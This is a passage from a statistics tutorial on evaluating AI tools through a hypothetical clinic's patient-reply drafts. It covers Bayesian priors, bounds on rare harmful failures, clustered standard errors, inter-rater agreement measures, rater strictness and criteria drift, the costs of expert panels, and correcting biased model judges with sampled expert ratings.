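The prior can also include earlier results. If the previous version of the tool passed 5 of 10 runs and the clinic gives those runs full weight, the estimate for the new version falls from 0.75 to 14/22, or 0.64. Giving them full weight makes sense only if the update changed little. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, simulated such updates and found that a few earlier runs helped rank new versions when there was little new data, but too many made the rankings worse once more new results were available.

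Some statisticians prefer to avoid priors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes software that uses conventional intervals, though it notes that Bayesian statements are closer to how practitioners already read an interval. With hundreds of runs and a moderate success rate, the two approaches give nearly the same answer.

### Outcomes with more than two categories

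Hariri and colleagues extend the calculation to graded outcomes. Each run falls into one of several categories, and the evaluator gives category $j$ a weight $w_j$. A uniform prior adds one imaginary run to each category. With $J$ categories, $N$ real runs and $n_j$ runs in category $j$, the estimated score for one task is

$$\mu=\sum_j w_j\,q_j,\qquad q_j=\frac{n_j+1}{N+J}$$

and its variance is

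$$\sigma^2=\frac{\sum_j w_j^2 q_j-\mu^2}{N+J+1}$$

Suppose ten replies include one dangerous one (weight 0), three incomplete ones (0.5) and six ready to send (1). Adding one to each count as a prior gives 2, 4 and 7 out of 13, so the score is 9/13, or 0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the clinic instead weights a dangerous reply at −2, the score drops to 0.38 and the standard deviation rises to 0.28. The harsher weight may be right, but the result now depends mostly on a rare outcome, and the one dangerous reply added by the prior has a large effect. A clinic that uses such weights needs more runs or a better-informed prior.

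The researchers also tested how many runs it takes for a ranking to settle. They ran 11 models 80 times on questions from each of four mathematics competitions, then resampled the results to see when the order matched the ranking from all 80 runs and stopped changing. Ranking by average success took about 27 runs on BrUMO'25 and 44 on HMMT'25, compared with about 49 and 70 for the best version of pass@k. The order didn't settle within 80 runs on AIME'25, or on any of the four competitions when there were 20 models.

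The comparison is somewhat unfair to pass@k. The researchers used the 80-run average as the correct ranking, and they prove that Bayesian scores with a uniform prior put models in exactly the same order as plain averages. Pass@k measures something else, so there was no particular reason to expect it to match that ranking quickly. The more useful finding is that ranking closely matched models can take many runs. In a simulation with 30 questions, the researchers needed about 199 runs per question, or nearly 6,000 answers from each model, to be 95% confident of the order of two models with true success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%.

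### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Now suppose the clinic looks for replies that could seriously harm a patient and finds none in $n$ runs. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

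If a tool gives no harmful replies in 300 runs, the 95% upper limit on its rate of harmful replies is about 1%. A tool with a 1% rate would still have about a 5% chance of giving none in 300 runs. The test therefore can't rule out rates up to about 1%, which would mean 10,000 harmful replies if patients used the tool a million times. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million runs without a harmful reply. Even at that rate, a million uses would have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

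The limit also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, the limit doubles to $6/n$. Repeating the same messages also weakens the limit. Thirty messages with ten runs each make 300 runs, but if failures depend entirely on the message, those runs amount to only 30 independent observations and the limit is about 10%.

A larger problem is that the test messages may differ from those patients send. Suppose 1% of real messages come from patients who take two interacting drugs, the test includes no such messages, and the tool fails on all of them. The overall failure rate could then be about 2%, or 20,000 harmful replies in a million. More successful runs on the test messages would not reduce the added 1%.

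A test result can stop applying after even small changes. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the screen in two of three runs, the share of tasks that Claude solved every time fell from 61% to 56%. The flight-delay programs that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested kept only a third of their improvement on flights from a later year. Neither study measured rare failures.

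Some industries aim for failure rates too low to confirm by testing the finished product. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. One aircraft would need about 340,000 years to fly three billion hours without such a failure. Safety engineers therefore also model how each part can fail and what would follow. This is much harder for a language model because nobody can list all the ways it can fail.

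### Error bars for related questions

When questions come in related groups, clustered standard errors replace the usual formula. They add up the deviations from the average within each group before squaring them:

$$SE=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_g\Big(\sum_{i\in g}(s_i-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on question $i$, $\bar s$ is the average and $g$ runs over the groups. Suppose the clinic's 100 messages come from ten patients with ten messages each, and the tool passes every message from seven patients and none from the other three. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of 4.6 points, while the clustered formula gives 14.5, the same as for ten independent messages. The clustered formula works poorly with only ten groups, so the real uncertainty may be larger.

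Repeated runs of one message are also a group. Their value depends on which of NIST's two kinds of accuracy the clinic wants to know, the one for these particular messages or the one for all similar messages. Suppose 100 unrelated messages have an average success rate of 70%, and the total variance of 0.21 consists of 0.11 from differences between messages and 0.10 from differences between runs. The standard errors are then:

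| Runs per message | These 100 messages | All similar messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 points | 4.6 points |
| 10 | 1.0 point | 3.5 points |

Treating the 1,000 runs in the second row as independent would give 1.4 points, which is too large for the first question and far too small for the second. NIST also warns that the usual formula gives unnecessarily wide intervals when an evaluator cares only about a fixed benchmark. If the clinic wants to know about all similar messages and can collect new ones cheaply, 1,000 different messages are much better than 100 messages run ten times each. The clinic still needs repeated runs to find out which messages the tool handles unreliably.

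### Estimating difficulty and ability together

An average can also mislead when systems face different questions. One solution is a model that gives each system $i$ an ability $a_i$ and each question $j$ a difficulty $d_j$:

$$\ln\frac{\theta_{ij}}{1-\theta_{ij}}=a_i-d_j$$

A system with ability 1 has a 73% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. A rival that gets 50% on the harder question has an ability of 2, so it is the better system even though 50% is lower than 73%. To put both questions on one scale, the evaluator needs some systems that answered both. This calculation also assumes that a question is equally difficult for every system, which is false if one system has memorised the answer.

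Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) apply statistical models of this type to AI benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, written for NIST. In tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks, the approach gave narrower intervals than simple averages for performance on similar questions, but it required more assumptions. It also showed that chemistry was especially hard for the models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

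*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, adds further levels, with runs grouped within questions, questions within subjects and subjects within broader domains. Such hierarchical models use partial pooling, which pulls estimates based on little data towards the overall average. Suppose a clinic's tool averages 70% across topics, and the spread between topics justifies giving that average the weight of ten messages. The estimate for a topic with 3 passes in 3 falls from 100% to (3 + 7)/(3 + 10), or 77%, while the estimate for one with 90 passes in 100 falls only from 90% to 88%.

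In one example from the framework, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives an average of about 78%, mainly because there are more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains, as a simple average of the two percentages would, but it also gives an interval wide enough to reflect how much the domains differ.

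The researchers recommend the method for tests with fewer than 20 results, where the prior matters most. They call their priors mildly informative, but under the prior for this example, the expected difference between domains is only about 0.1 on the log-odds scale in the equation above, while coding and reasoning differ by 1.8. Thousands of answers outweighed the prior here, but with ten answers per domain it would probably have made the two estimates almost equal.

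Their rule for declaring two models equivalent is also risky. It applies when the narrower interval lies inside the wider one. A tool that passes 8 of 10 runs has an interval from 48% to 94%, which contains the interval of about 88% to 92% for a tool that passes 900 of 1,000. Under the rule, they would count as equivalent, although the first tool's true pass rate could easily be 30 points lower. It is safer to estimate the difference between the tools and call them equivalent only if every difference in the interval is too small to matter.

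## Expert raters and their disagreement

Running a tool more often gives the clinic more replies to grade but doesn't improve the grades. Doctors often grade the replies to patients, and they disagree with one another. The clinic should consider the cause of a disagreement when deciding how hard to try to remove it. Sometimes a doctor has made a mistake by overlooking a sentence, but two doctors who read the same sentence and weigh the risk differently may both be right.

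### Building a panel

The best raters are usually people who do the task themselves. METR recruited active maintainers rather than programmers in general. The clinic could choose doctors who regularly answer patients' messages, plus a pharmacist for questions about drug interactions.

The experts need to know what their scores are for. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, describes a team that told its experts a model judge would later apply their criteria. The team thought the experts might otherwise treat the work as an ordinary human assessment. After such a briefing, the doctors score the same few practice drafts separately, compare their scores, and write down how to handle the cases they disagreed on. The clinic should leave these drafts out of its reliability figures, because the doctors have already discussed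 them.

The clinic then removes the tools' names and shuffles the drafts, ideally with some replies by human doctors mixed in. The doctors rating them may still recognise a model's style, as METR conceded its maintainers might.

At least two doctors should independently score some of the same drafts. In *iRULER* (2026), a study of rubric-based AI evaluation for revising texts, two English tutors rated 96 essays after a short online orientation. Both rated 24 of the essays, and each rated another 36 alone. This took 120 readings instead of the 192 needed if both tutors had rated every essay, but the 24 shared essays are the only evidence of how reliable the scores for the other 72 are.

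When two doctors give a draft widely different scores, a third can decide, or the two can discuss it. Discussion catches oversights, but the more senior doctor may simply win. The clinic should therefore save the original scores and calculate reliability from those. It should also mix a few scored drafts back into the pile some weeks later to see whether each doctor gives the same score again.

### Choosing a measure of agreement

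Basic kappa works for two raters and unordered categories. Other designs need other measures:

| Measure | Where it fits |
|---|---|
| Weighted kappa | Two raters, ordered levels |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, with gaps where someone didn't rate an output |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | Numerical scores, especially if the clinic will average them |

Weighted kappa gives each pair of scores $i$ and $j$ a penalty $d_{ij}$, such as the distance between them or its square. If $O_{ij}$ is the share of outputs that received this pair and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, then

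$$\kappa_w = 1-\frac{\sum_{ij} d_{ij}O_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} d_{ij}E_{ij}}$$

In the earlier example of two doctors, changing the penalty raised kappa from 0.50 to 0.90, so a weighted kappa means little unless the evaluator states the weights.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same output and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set. Alpha suits a panel in which each doctor rates a different, overlapping selection of drafts, though it excludes drafts with only one rating.

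The ICC divides the variance of the scores into parts. Suppose real differences between drafts contribute 1.0, differences in the doctors' strictness 0.5, and everything else 0.5. There are two common versions:

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}}=\frac{1.0}{1.0+0.5+0.5}=0.50 \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}}=\frac{1.0}{1.0+0.5}=0.67$$

The consistency version ignores differences in how strict the doctors are. It is the right choice if every doctor scores every draft and the clinic only wants to rank the drafts, because a doctor who always gives one point less doesn't change the order. The clinic needs the agreement version if it sends every draft that scores 7 or more, because one point less can then decide whether a patient gets the reply.

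### When almost everything passes

Suppose two doctors each approve 90 of 100 drafts and give the same verdict on 90:

| | Second doctor approves | Second doctor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor approves | 85 | 5 |
| First doctor rejects | 5 | 5 |

Chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or only 0.44. If each doctor had approved half the drafts and they had still agreed on 90, kappa would have been 0.80. For the same rate of agreement, kappa is lower when one verdict is much more common than the other, which statisticians call the prevalence problem. Krippendorff's alpha has the same problem and comes to 0.45 here.

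The low kappa reflects a real weakness. When one doctor approves a draft, the other does so 94% of the time, but when one rejects a draft, the other rejects it only half the time. A clinic worried about harmful replies needs the second figure. Gwet's AC1, an alternative that corrects for chance differently, gives 0.88 for the same table, which hides the disagreement about rejections. Reporting both percentages is more informative than choosing between kappa and AC1.

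The estimate is also imprecise because so few drafts fail, and the 95% interval for this kappa runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8. Adding drafts that are likely to fail would give a better estimate of how doctors rate bad drafts. But it would also raise kappa by changing the mix of good and bad drafts, so the new kappa wouldn't apply to the clinic's ordinary drafts.

### What more raters buy

Let $\rho$ be the reliability of a single rater, meaning the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between outputs. The remaining $1-\rho$ is error. Averaging $k$ independent ratings divides the error variance by $k$, so the reliability of the average is

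$$\frac{\rho}{\rho+(1-\rho)/k}=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

| One rater | Two | Three | Five | Nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

If one doctor's ratings have a reliability of 0.5, adding two more doctors raises the reliability to 0.75, and adding another six raises it only to 0.90. Training the doctors better may cost less than hiring those last six.

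The formula assumes that the doctors' errors are independent. If they all learned the same outdated advice about a drug, averaging won't remove the error, and their close agreement will make the scores look reliable.

Adding raters per draft is also a poor use of time if the clinic only wants a tool's average score and has plenty of drafts. With $\rho = 0.5$, reading 300 drafts once each gives half the variance of reading 100 drafts three times each. Several doctors should share the 300, or one doctor's strictness will shift the average. Extra raters are worth adding when an individual draft's score has consequences, for instance when it will be the gold label for testing a model judge.

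### Three causes of disagreement

Doctors can disagree about a draft because one of them made a mistake, such as missing the line that lists the signs of bleeding. They can also apply different standards, as when one rejects any draft without a phone number and another accepts it. They can also disagree because some drafts have more than one defensible rating.

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two reasons for the last case. A task is ambiguous if it leaves out context, as when a patient mentions "a blood thinner" without naming it. It is vague if it uses a concept with no clear definition, such as "plain language" in the clinic's rubric. More information about the patient would fix the ambiguity but wouldn't settle what counts as plain language.

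The causes leave different patterns in the ratings:

| Cause | If the same doctor rates the draft again | Where doctors differ |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The rating often changes | Scattered across drafts |
| Strictness | The rating stays the same | One doctor is lower on nearly everything |
| Several defensible ratings | The rating may change or stay | Concentrated on certain drafts |

The clinic can't tell from low agreement alone whether most disagreement is carelessness. If it is, there is a case for paying for more careful raters and no longer analysing the disagreement that remains. Experts in GDPval agreed with one another 71% of the time, and METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of changes that their projects had already merged, but slips or firmly held views could produce either figure.

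Repeat ratings help to tell them apart. Suppose two doctors give different verdicts on 20% of drafts, and each doctor contradicts his or her own earlier verdict on 6%. If slips were the only cause and both doctors were equally careless, they would differ from each other on only 6% too. Let $s$ be the rate of self-contradiction and $d$ the share of drafts on which the doctors would differ even without slips. If slips are random, the total disagreement is

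$$d(1-s)+(1-d)s = 0.20$$

With $s = 0.06$, $d$ is about 16%. More careful raters would still disagree on about one draft in six, so carelessness is a minor cause. If the doctors contradicted themselves on 18% of drafts, carelessness would explain most of the disagreement.

The test can miss slips, because a doctor who remembers a draft may repeat the old verdict. A rater may also choose a verdict just to be consistent. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a participant who twice gave an output a bad grade only to match earlier grades. The test can also make a careful doctor look careless, because a doctor who is torn between two reasonable verdicts may choose differently each time. Asking whether the other verdict would also have been reasonable distinguishes this doctor from one who misread the draft.

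Model judges can be given the same test, with no memory of their earlier verdicts. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that their ratings are often inconsistent across runs, so a judge that agrees with a doctor on one run may disagree on the next.

### Adjusting for strict and lenient raters

Strictness is the easiest of the three causes to correct. A simple model splits the score that doctor $j$ gives draft $i$ into an overall average, the quality of the draft, the leniency of the doctor, and error:

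$$x_{ij}=\mu+q_i+b_j+e_{ij}$$

Suppose Dr Adams scores all of one tool's drafts and gives them an average of 6.0, while Dr Brown scores all of a second tool's drafts and gives them an average of 6.5. Both doctors also score 20 further drafts, and Adams's scores for these average one point lower than Brown's. Brown would probably have given the first tool's drafts about 7.0, so the first tool is probably better despite its lower average.

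Without shared drafts, nobody could tell a strict doctor from a bad tool. Even 20 shared drafts are barely enough. If the gap between the doctors' scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 points from draft to draft, the 95% interval for the average gap is 0.3 to 1.7 points. Brown's average for the first tool could then be between 6.3 and 7.7, so the second tool may still be slightly better. Having each doctor score the same number of drafts from both tools would have avoided most of this problem.

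For pass/fail verdicts, the clinic can reuse the previous section's model of ability and difficulty, replacing ability with the draft's quality and difficulty with the doctor's severity.

These models assume that a strict doctor is equally strict about everything. If a doctor is strict only about drug safety, the model will correct her scores too much on routine drafts and too little on dangerous ones. The adjustment also treats the panel's average strictness as correct. If one doctor in five rejects drafts because she knows of a drug interaction that the others have missed, the model treats her rejections as strictness and partly cancels them. The clinic should read a strict doctor's reasons before correcting her scores.

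### Keeping the distribution

Under a majority label, a draft that six of ten doctors approve counts the same as one that all ten approve. If six doctors approve each draft from one tool and all ten approve each draft from another, both tools score 100%. Keeping the individual ratings preserves the difference and lets each user of the data choose a cutoff later.

This takes more raters than most panels have. If two of three doctors approve a draft, the 95% interval for the share of all such doctors who would approve it runs from about 9% to 99%. Three ratings per draft can still show how common disagreement is across a large set, but they provide very little information about any one draft. The distribution also includes raters' mistakes as well as real differences of opinion, so the clinic should correct obvious errors first.

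### One answer or every reasonable answer

A distribution can also mislead if raters had to choose one answer when they thought two were reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper on gold labels, compares this "forced choice" with asking raters to select every rating that could reasonably apply. It calls the selected ratings a response set.

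Suppose 20 doctors have to say whether a draft could harm the patient. Four think only "yes" is reasonable, ten think only "no" is, and six could defend either. If the six split evenly when forced to choose, the result is

$$\begin{pmatrix}\text{Yes}\\ \text{No}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.5\\0&1&0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0.5\\0.3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.35\\0.65\end{pmatrix}$$

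The column to the right of the matrix lists the share of doctors with each response set (only "yes", only "no", or both). The matrix shows how the doctors turn those sets into single answers. Here, 7 doctors answer "yes" and 13 answer "no". If they could select both, 10 would include "yes" and 16 "no".

Seven "yes" answers and 13 "no" answers aren't enough to work out how many doctors consider each answer reasonable. The same split could arise if every doctor considered only their own answer reasonable, or if one considered only "yes" reasonable, seven only "no", and 12 both. Seven doctors would consider "yes" reasonable in the first case, and 13 in the second. A clinic that blocks any draft that at least half its doctors could reasonably call harmful would send the draft in the first case and block it in the second.

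Guerdan and colleagues prove that the response sets can be recovered only if every combination of answers has its own option. For a yes/no question, it is enough to add "maybe" and tell raters to use it when both answers are reasonable. A five-point scale has 31 possible combinations, so letting raters tick several levels is more practical.

Forced choice can also make a bad model judge look good. Suppose one judge assesses the draft as the 20 doctors do, with the same uncertainty, but always answers "yes" when unsure. Over many runs, it answers "yes" 50% of the time, compared with the doctors' 35%. Another judge is never unsure and matches the doctors' 35% exactly, but it makes the wrong decision under the clinic's blocking rule.

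To find out how much this affects real choices, the researchers used 11 rating tasks, on properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. Each judge answered every item ten times in both formats. The people in the existing datasets had only made forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate their response sets. They used a parameter $\beta$, the probability that a rater who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one:

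$$\text{share including yes}=\text{share choosing yes}+\beta\times\text{share choosing no}$$

In the clinic's example, $\beta$ is 0.15 / 0.65, or about 0.23. The researchers tried a range of $\beta$ values for people, based on the values they measured in the judges. $\beta$ differed widely among the judges, from 0.1 to 0.53 on one task about the fluency of summaries.

In the toxicity task, the judges rated online comments. An earlier version of the paper, with eight judges, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh by forced-choice agreement. Mistral Small was best when the judges were measured against the simulated response sets, and Claude's decisions about what to block were 30% less consistent with people's. In the published version, with nine judges, the largest loss from choosing a judge the usual way is 31%.

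Those figures depend on the simulation, in which the "true" ranking is the ranking for an assumed $\beta$. The researchers held $\beta$ constant across all items in a task, although people are surely torn more often over borderline comments than over clear ones. The experiment shows that the usual validation can go badly wrong, but it is weaker evidence of how often it does. On one of the language-inference tasks, the usual method and the simulated response sets picked the same judge. But on the fluency task, a forced-choice measure picked a poor judge even when the researchers assumed that people were never torn, because the judges themselves were torn.

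Collecting both kinds of rating for just 100 outputs was enough to estimate $\beta$ and choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets. According to the guide in the code repository for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, raters may find it easier to tick every reasonable answer to a yes/no question than to choose one, but this may be slower when there are many options.

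The guide also reports that response sets with careless errors still rank judges well, because the same errors affect every judge's comparison with the human raters. If that holds generally, these errors do less harm to the choice of judge than consistent differences in how people and judges resolve doubt. They still distort the estimate of how good the chosen judge is.

Raters could avoid deciding by ticking every answer, just as they can by choosing the middle of a five-point scale. According to the guide, forcing them to choose one answer only conceals their uncertainty. That is true when a doctor is torn between answers, but not when a doctor wants to finish early. The clinic can include a few clear-cut drafts and check that its doctors tick only one answer for each.

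Evaluators who have only forced-choice data should at least compare the judge's distribution of answers with the raters', instead of comparing majority labels. The earlier version of the paper recommends KL divergence for this, while the repository recommends JS divergence, a related measure, so the best choice is still unclear.

### Criteria that change during grading

A rater's standards can also change during grading. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift" after watching nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that suggests yes/no criteria, asks the user to grade some outputs, and picks the automatic checks that best match those grades. The practitioners graded lists of names and other entities that a model had extracted from tweets.

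Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they also had to grade some outputs to find out what their criteria were. Some added criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted the criteria they had. Two of those who reinterpreted their criteria began by failing any list that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided that a list could pass if most of its items were proper nouns.

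Shankar and colleagues doubt that the participants' criteria would have settled with more time, because the participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw, and new outputs would prompt new changes. This is plausible, but they didn't follow anyone long enough to test it. The participants were also software practitioners working on a task the researchers had supplied. A doctor who has answered patients' questions for 20 years might start with firmer criteria.

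Later work suggests that experts' criteria change too. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), both subject experts and lay users revised their criteria after seeing outputs. The paper leaves open whether this is real drift or a kind of overfitting, in which people fit their criteria to quirks of the outputs they happen to see. It treats this as a greater concern for experts, who had already set criteria from their own knowledge. In the clinic, a doctor who notices after ten drafts that the rubric never mentions bleeding can improve it, but might also lower the standard by no longer expecting a phone number because none of the drafts has one.

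The experts in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* mostly made their criteria more descriptive during the first review, especially the questions that guided the model judge. When they later compared chatbot replies with the judge's scores, they still disagreed with some of its rankings despite the clearer wording.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested whether a model could clarify a rubric without human ratings. An editor model split the rubrics for three datasets into 75 smaller criteria. It then rewrote the criteria on which five model judges disagreed most, adding examples on which all five had agreed. Afterward, the judges agreed more with one another, but no more with people. A panel of doctors that trains on shared examples runs a similar risk, because its members can learn to give the same score without becoming more accurate.

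The clinic can allow for drift by running a pilot in which the doctors may change the rubric. It then fixes the wording and has them grade every draft, including those from the pilot. Otherwise the result can depend on the order of grading. If the practitioners who relaxed their rule about proper nouns had graded one model's lists in the morning and another's in the afternoon, a list with eight proper nouns out of ten would have failed for the first model and passed for the second.

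## The cost of expert review and how model judges reduce it

Paying doctors to grade every draft is expensive, and the clinic has to pay again for each new tool. A model judge costs almost nothing per draft, but it can consistently score too high or too low. The clinic can have the judge score every draft and doctors score a random sample, which shows how far the judge's average is from theirs. How much this saves depends mainly on how well the judge's scores predict the doctors'.

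### What a panel costs

If $k$ experts each spend $t$ hours on each of $n$ outputs, at an hourly rate of $w$, the study costs

$$n \times k \times t \times w + \text{recruitment} + \text{training} + \text{adjudication}$$

Suppose a clinic has two doctors grade each of 200 drafts, and each doctor spends six minutes per draft at $150 an hour. The grading takes 40 hours and costs $6,000. The clinic also trains four doctors for two hours each ($1,200), pays a third doctor to settle the 20% of drafts on which the first two disagree ($600), and spends $1,000 on recruitment and coordination. These additional costs make up about a third of the $8,800 total.

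Published rates vary widely, so they are only a rough guide. Two experts with master's degrees in law earned $15 an hour for work on *LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese test of legal chatbots. Legal experts earned about $30 an hour, roughly four times the minimum wage, for revising and evaluating questions and answers in *KoBLEX* (2025), a Korean legal test. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers spent 242 hours grading AI-written legal work. The paper values this time at about $48,500, using $125 an hour for lawyers from a data company and $1,000 an hour for those from a partner firm. At those rates, the firm's lawyers must have worked about 21 of the 242 hours, which make up 43% of the dollar total.

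The cost of medical experts varies just as much. In *TN-Eval* (2025), each evaluation of a therapy note by a licensed therapist cost $190. The 150 evaluations cost $28,500, and human-written notes for comparison added $10,300. These costs limited the study to 50 conversations. Physicians received only $4 per item for *ProMedical* (2026), although all had at least five years of clinical practice. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese medical test, physicians received about 860,000 yen for roughly 80 hours of writing and reviewing cases, or 10,750 yen an hour. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a figure of up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

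Some of this spread comes from differences between countries, but the time per item also matters. The *KoBLEX* experts reviewed 80 items in an estimated 2.5 hours, or less than two minutes each. A clinic will therefore learn more by timing its own doctors on 20 drafts than by looking up what others paid.

Costs rise quickly when the outputs are long. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited experts with at least four years' experience and put them through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Each model produced three outputs for each of 220 tasks, and three experts compared each output with a professional's work. Each model therefore required 1,980 comparisons, which took over an hour each on average.

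An expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average, which Patwardhan and colleagues value at $86 using median wages. At that rate, about $47 an hour, grading one model would cost about $94,000 if each comparison took an hour, and grading all seven models in the study would cost about $650,000. The real cost could be lower if experts ranked several models' outputs in one sitting, or higher because experts this experienced usually earn more than the median. Repeating the grading for newer models is also difficult. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decisions, warns that an organisation eventually loses access to the experts it used.

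Expert review also uses up most of what a company might save by using a model. A professional working alone takes 404 minutes to complete a GDPval task, at a cost of $361, while GPT-5 costs 474 times less. But if an expert reviews each output and redoes the task whenever the model's work isn't better than a professional's, the total cost falls only by a factor of 1.18 with GPT-5 and rises with GPT-4o. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones should need less rework. But each review costs $86, so even a model that never needed rework would cut the total cost only by a factor of about four.

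### Why high agreement isn't enough

Model judges cost so much less than experts that evaluators may want to use them instead. In *JHealthBench-L*, 30,780 judgements by a model cost $28.70, or about a tenth of a cent each. PaperBench put the cost of its judge at $66 per submission, even with very long rubrics.

Researchers usually justify replacing experts with a model judge by checking how often the two agree. OpenAI trained an automated grader for GDPval that agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and don't consider the grader a full substitute. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) used a model judge to decide whether AI outputs on the same 220 GDPval tasks were as good as an expert's. The judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%, but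 with so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 84%.

The main problem would remain even with a larger check, because an agreement rate doesn't show the direction of the mistakes. Random mistakes largely cancel out in an average, but a judge that prefers long replies will prefer them every time. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge with 90% agreement can overrate one tool by 10 points and underrate another by 10. Such a judge could therefore reverse a lead of almost 20 points.

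In an extreme case, a judge can reverse the whole ranking. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and every tool correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong. The better a tool is, the more often it disagrees with the judge, so the best tool comes last. Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When they used Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key, the order of the ten leading models changed considerably, even though Llama had answered 79% of the questions correctly.

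Agreement also depends on what the judge is assessing. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, cites a study of empathic communication in which weighted kappa between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions. An average would hide the dimensions on which the judge barely agreed with experts. Judges also tend to give similar scores to everything and avoid the extreme categories, where a clinic would expect to find its dangerous drafts, according to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

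Very high agreement between a model judge and people can make false findings more likely. In the simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, biased judges produced the most false positives on numerical scores when their agreement with people was almost perfect. This is probably because their scores had little random error, so even a small bias looked statistically significant. With yes/no scores, higher agreement did reduce the risk, but at a kappa of 0.81 the false-positive rate was still about 37%, rather than the intended 5%.

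The same paper gives an example with invented data. A student adds rules for plain writing to a tool that gives feedback on practice job interviews. A model judge scores 60 sessions, and its scores show no real difference between the old and new versions. But the judge gives longer feedback higher scores, and the new rules make the feedback shorter. The student then scores a random 15 sessions per version by hand and uses those scores to correct the judge's. After the correction, the new version is 1.43 points better out of 25, close to the 1.5 points built into the data. The judge's ICC with the student's scores was 0.83, high enough that many researchers would have skipped the correction.

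### Correcting the judge with a sample of expert ratings

Suppose the clinic's judge scores 2,000 drafts and approves 80% of them. Doctors then read a random 100 of the 2,000:

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve | 68 | 2 |
| Doctors reject | 13 | 17 |

The judge agrees with the doctors on 85 drafts, and kappa is 0.60. The judge's verdicts alone give an approval rate of 80%, with a 95% interval of 78% to 82%. But in the sample, the judge approved 81 drafts and the doctors approved only 70, so the judge's rate is about 11 points too high. Subtracting that difference gives a corrected rate of 69%.

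In general, let $\hat y_i$ be the judge's score for draft $i$, $y_i$ the doctors' score, and $S$ the random sample of $n$ drafts that the doctors read. The corrected average is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i+\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}(y_i-\hat y_i)$$

This removes the bias whatever mistakes the judge makes. Let $J$ be the average score the judge would give over all such drafts and $H$ the average the doctors would give. The expected value of the first term is $J$. Because the sample is random, the expected value of the second is $H-J$, so the two add up to $H$. Even if the judge approved every draft, the corrected rate would be 100% minus 30 points, or 70%, the same rate the doctors found on their own.

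A good judge makes the result more precise as well. The same calculation can start from the doctors' average:

$$70\%+(80\%-81\%)=69\%$$

The judge approved a slightly higher share of the sample than of the full set, which suggests that the sample was slightly easier, so the doctors' figure comes down by one point. This adjustment lowers the standard error from 4.6 points to 3.8. The 100 drafts the doctors read now give as precise an estimate as about 148 would without the judge.

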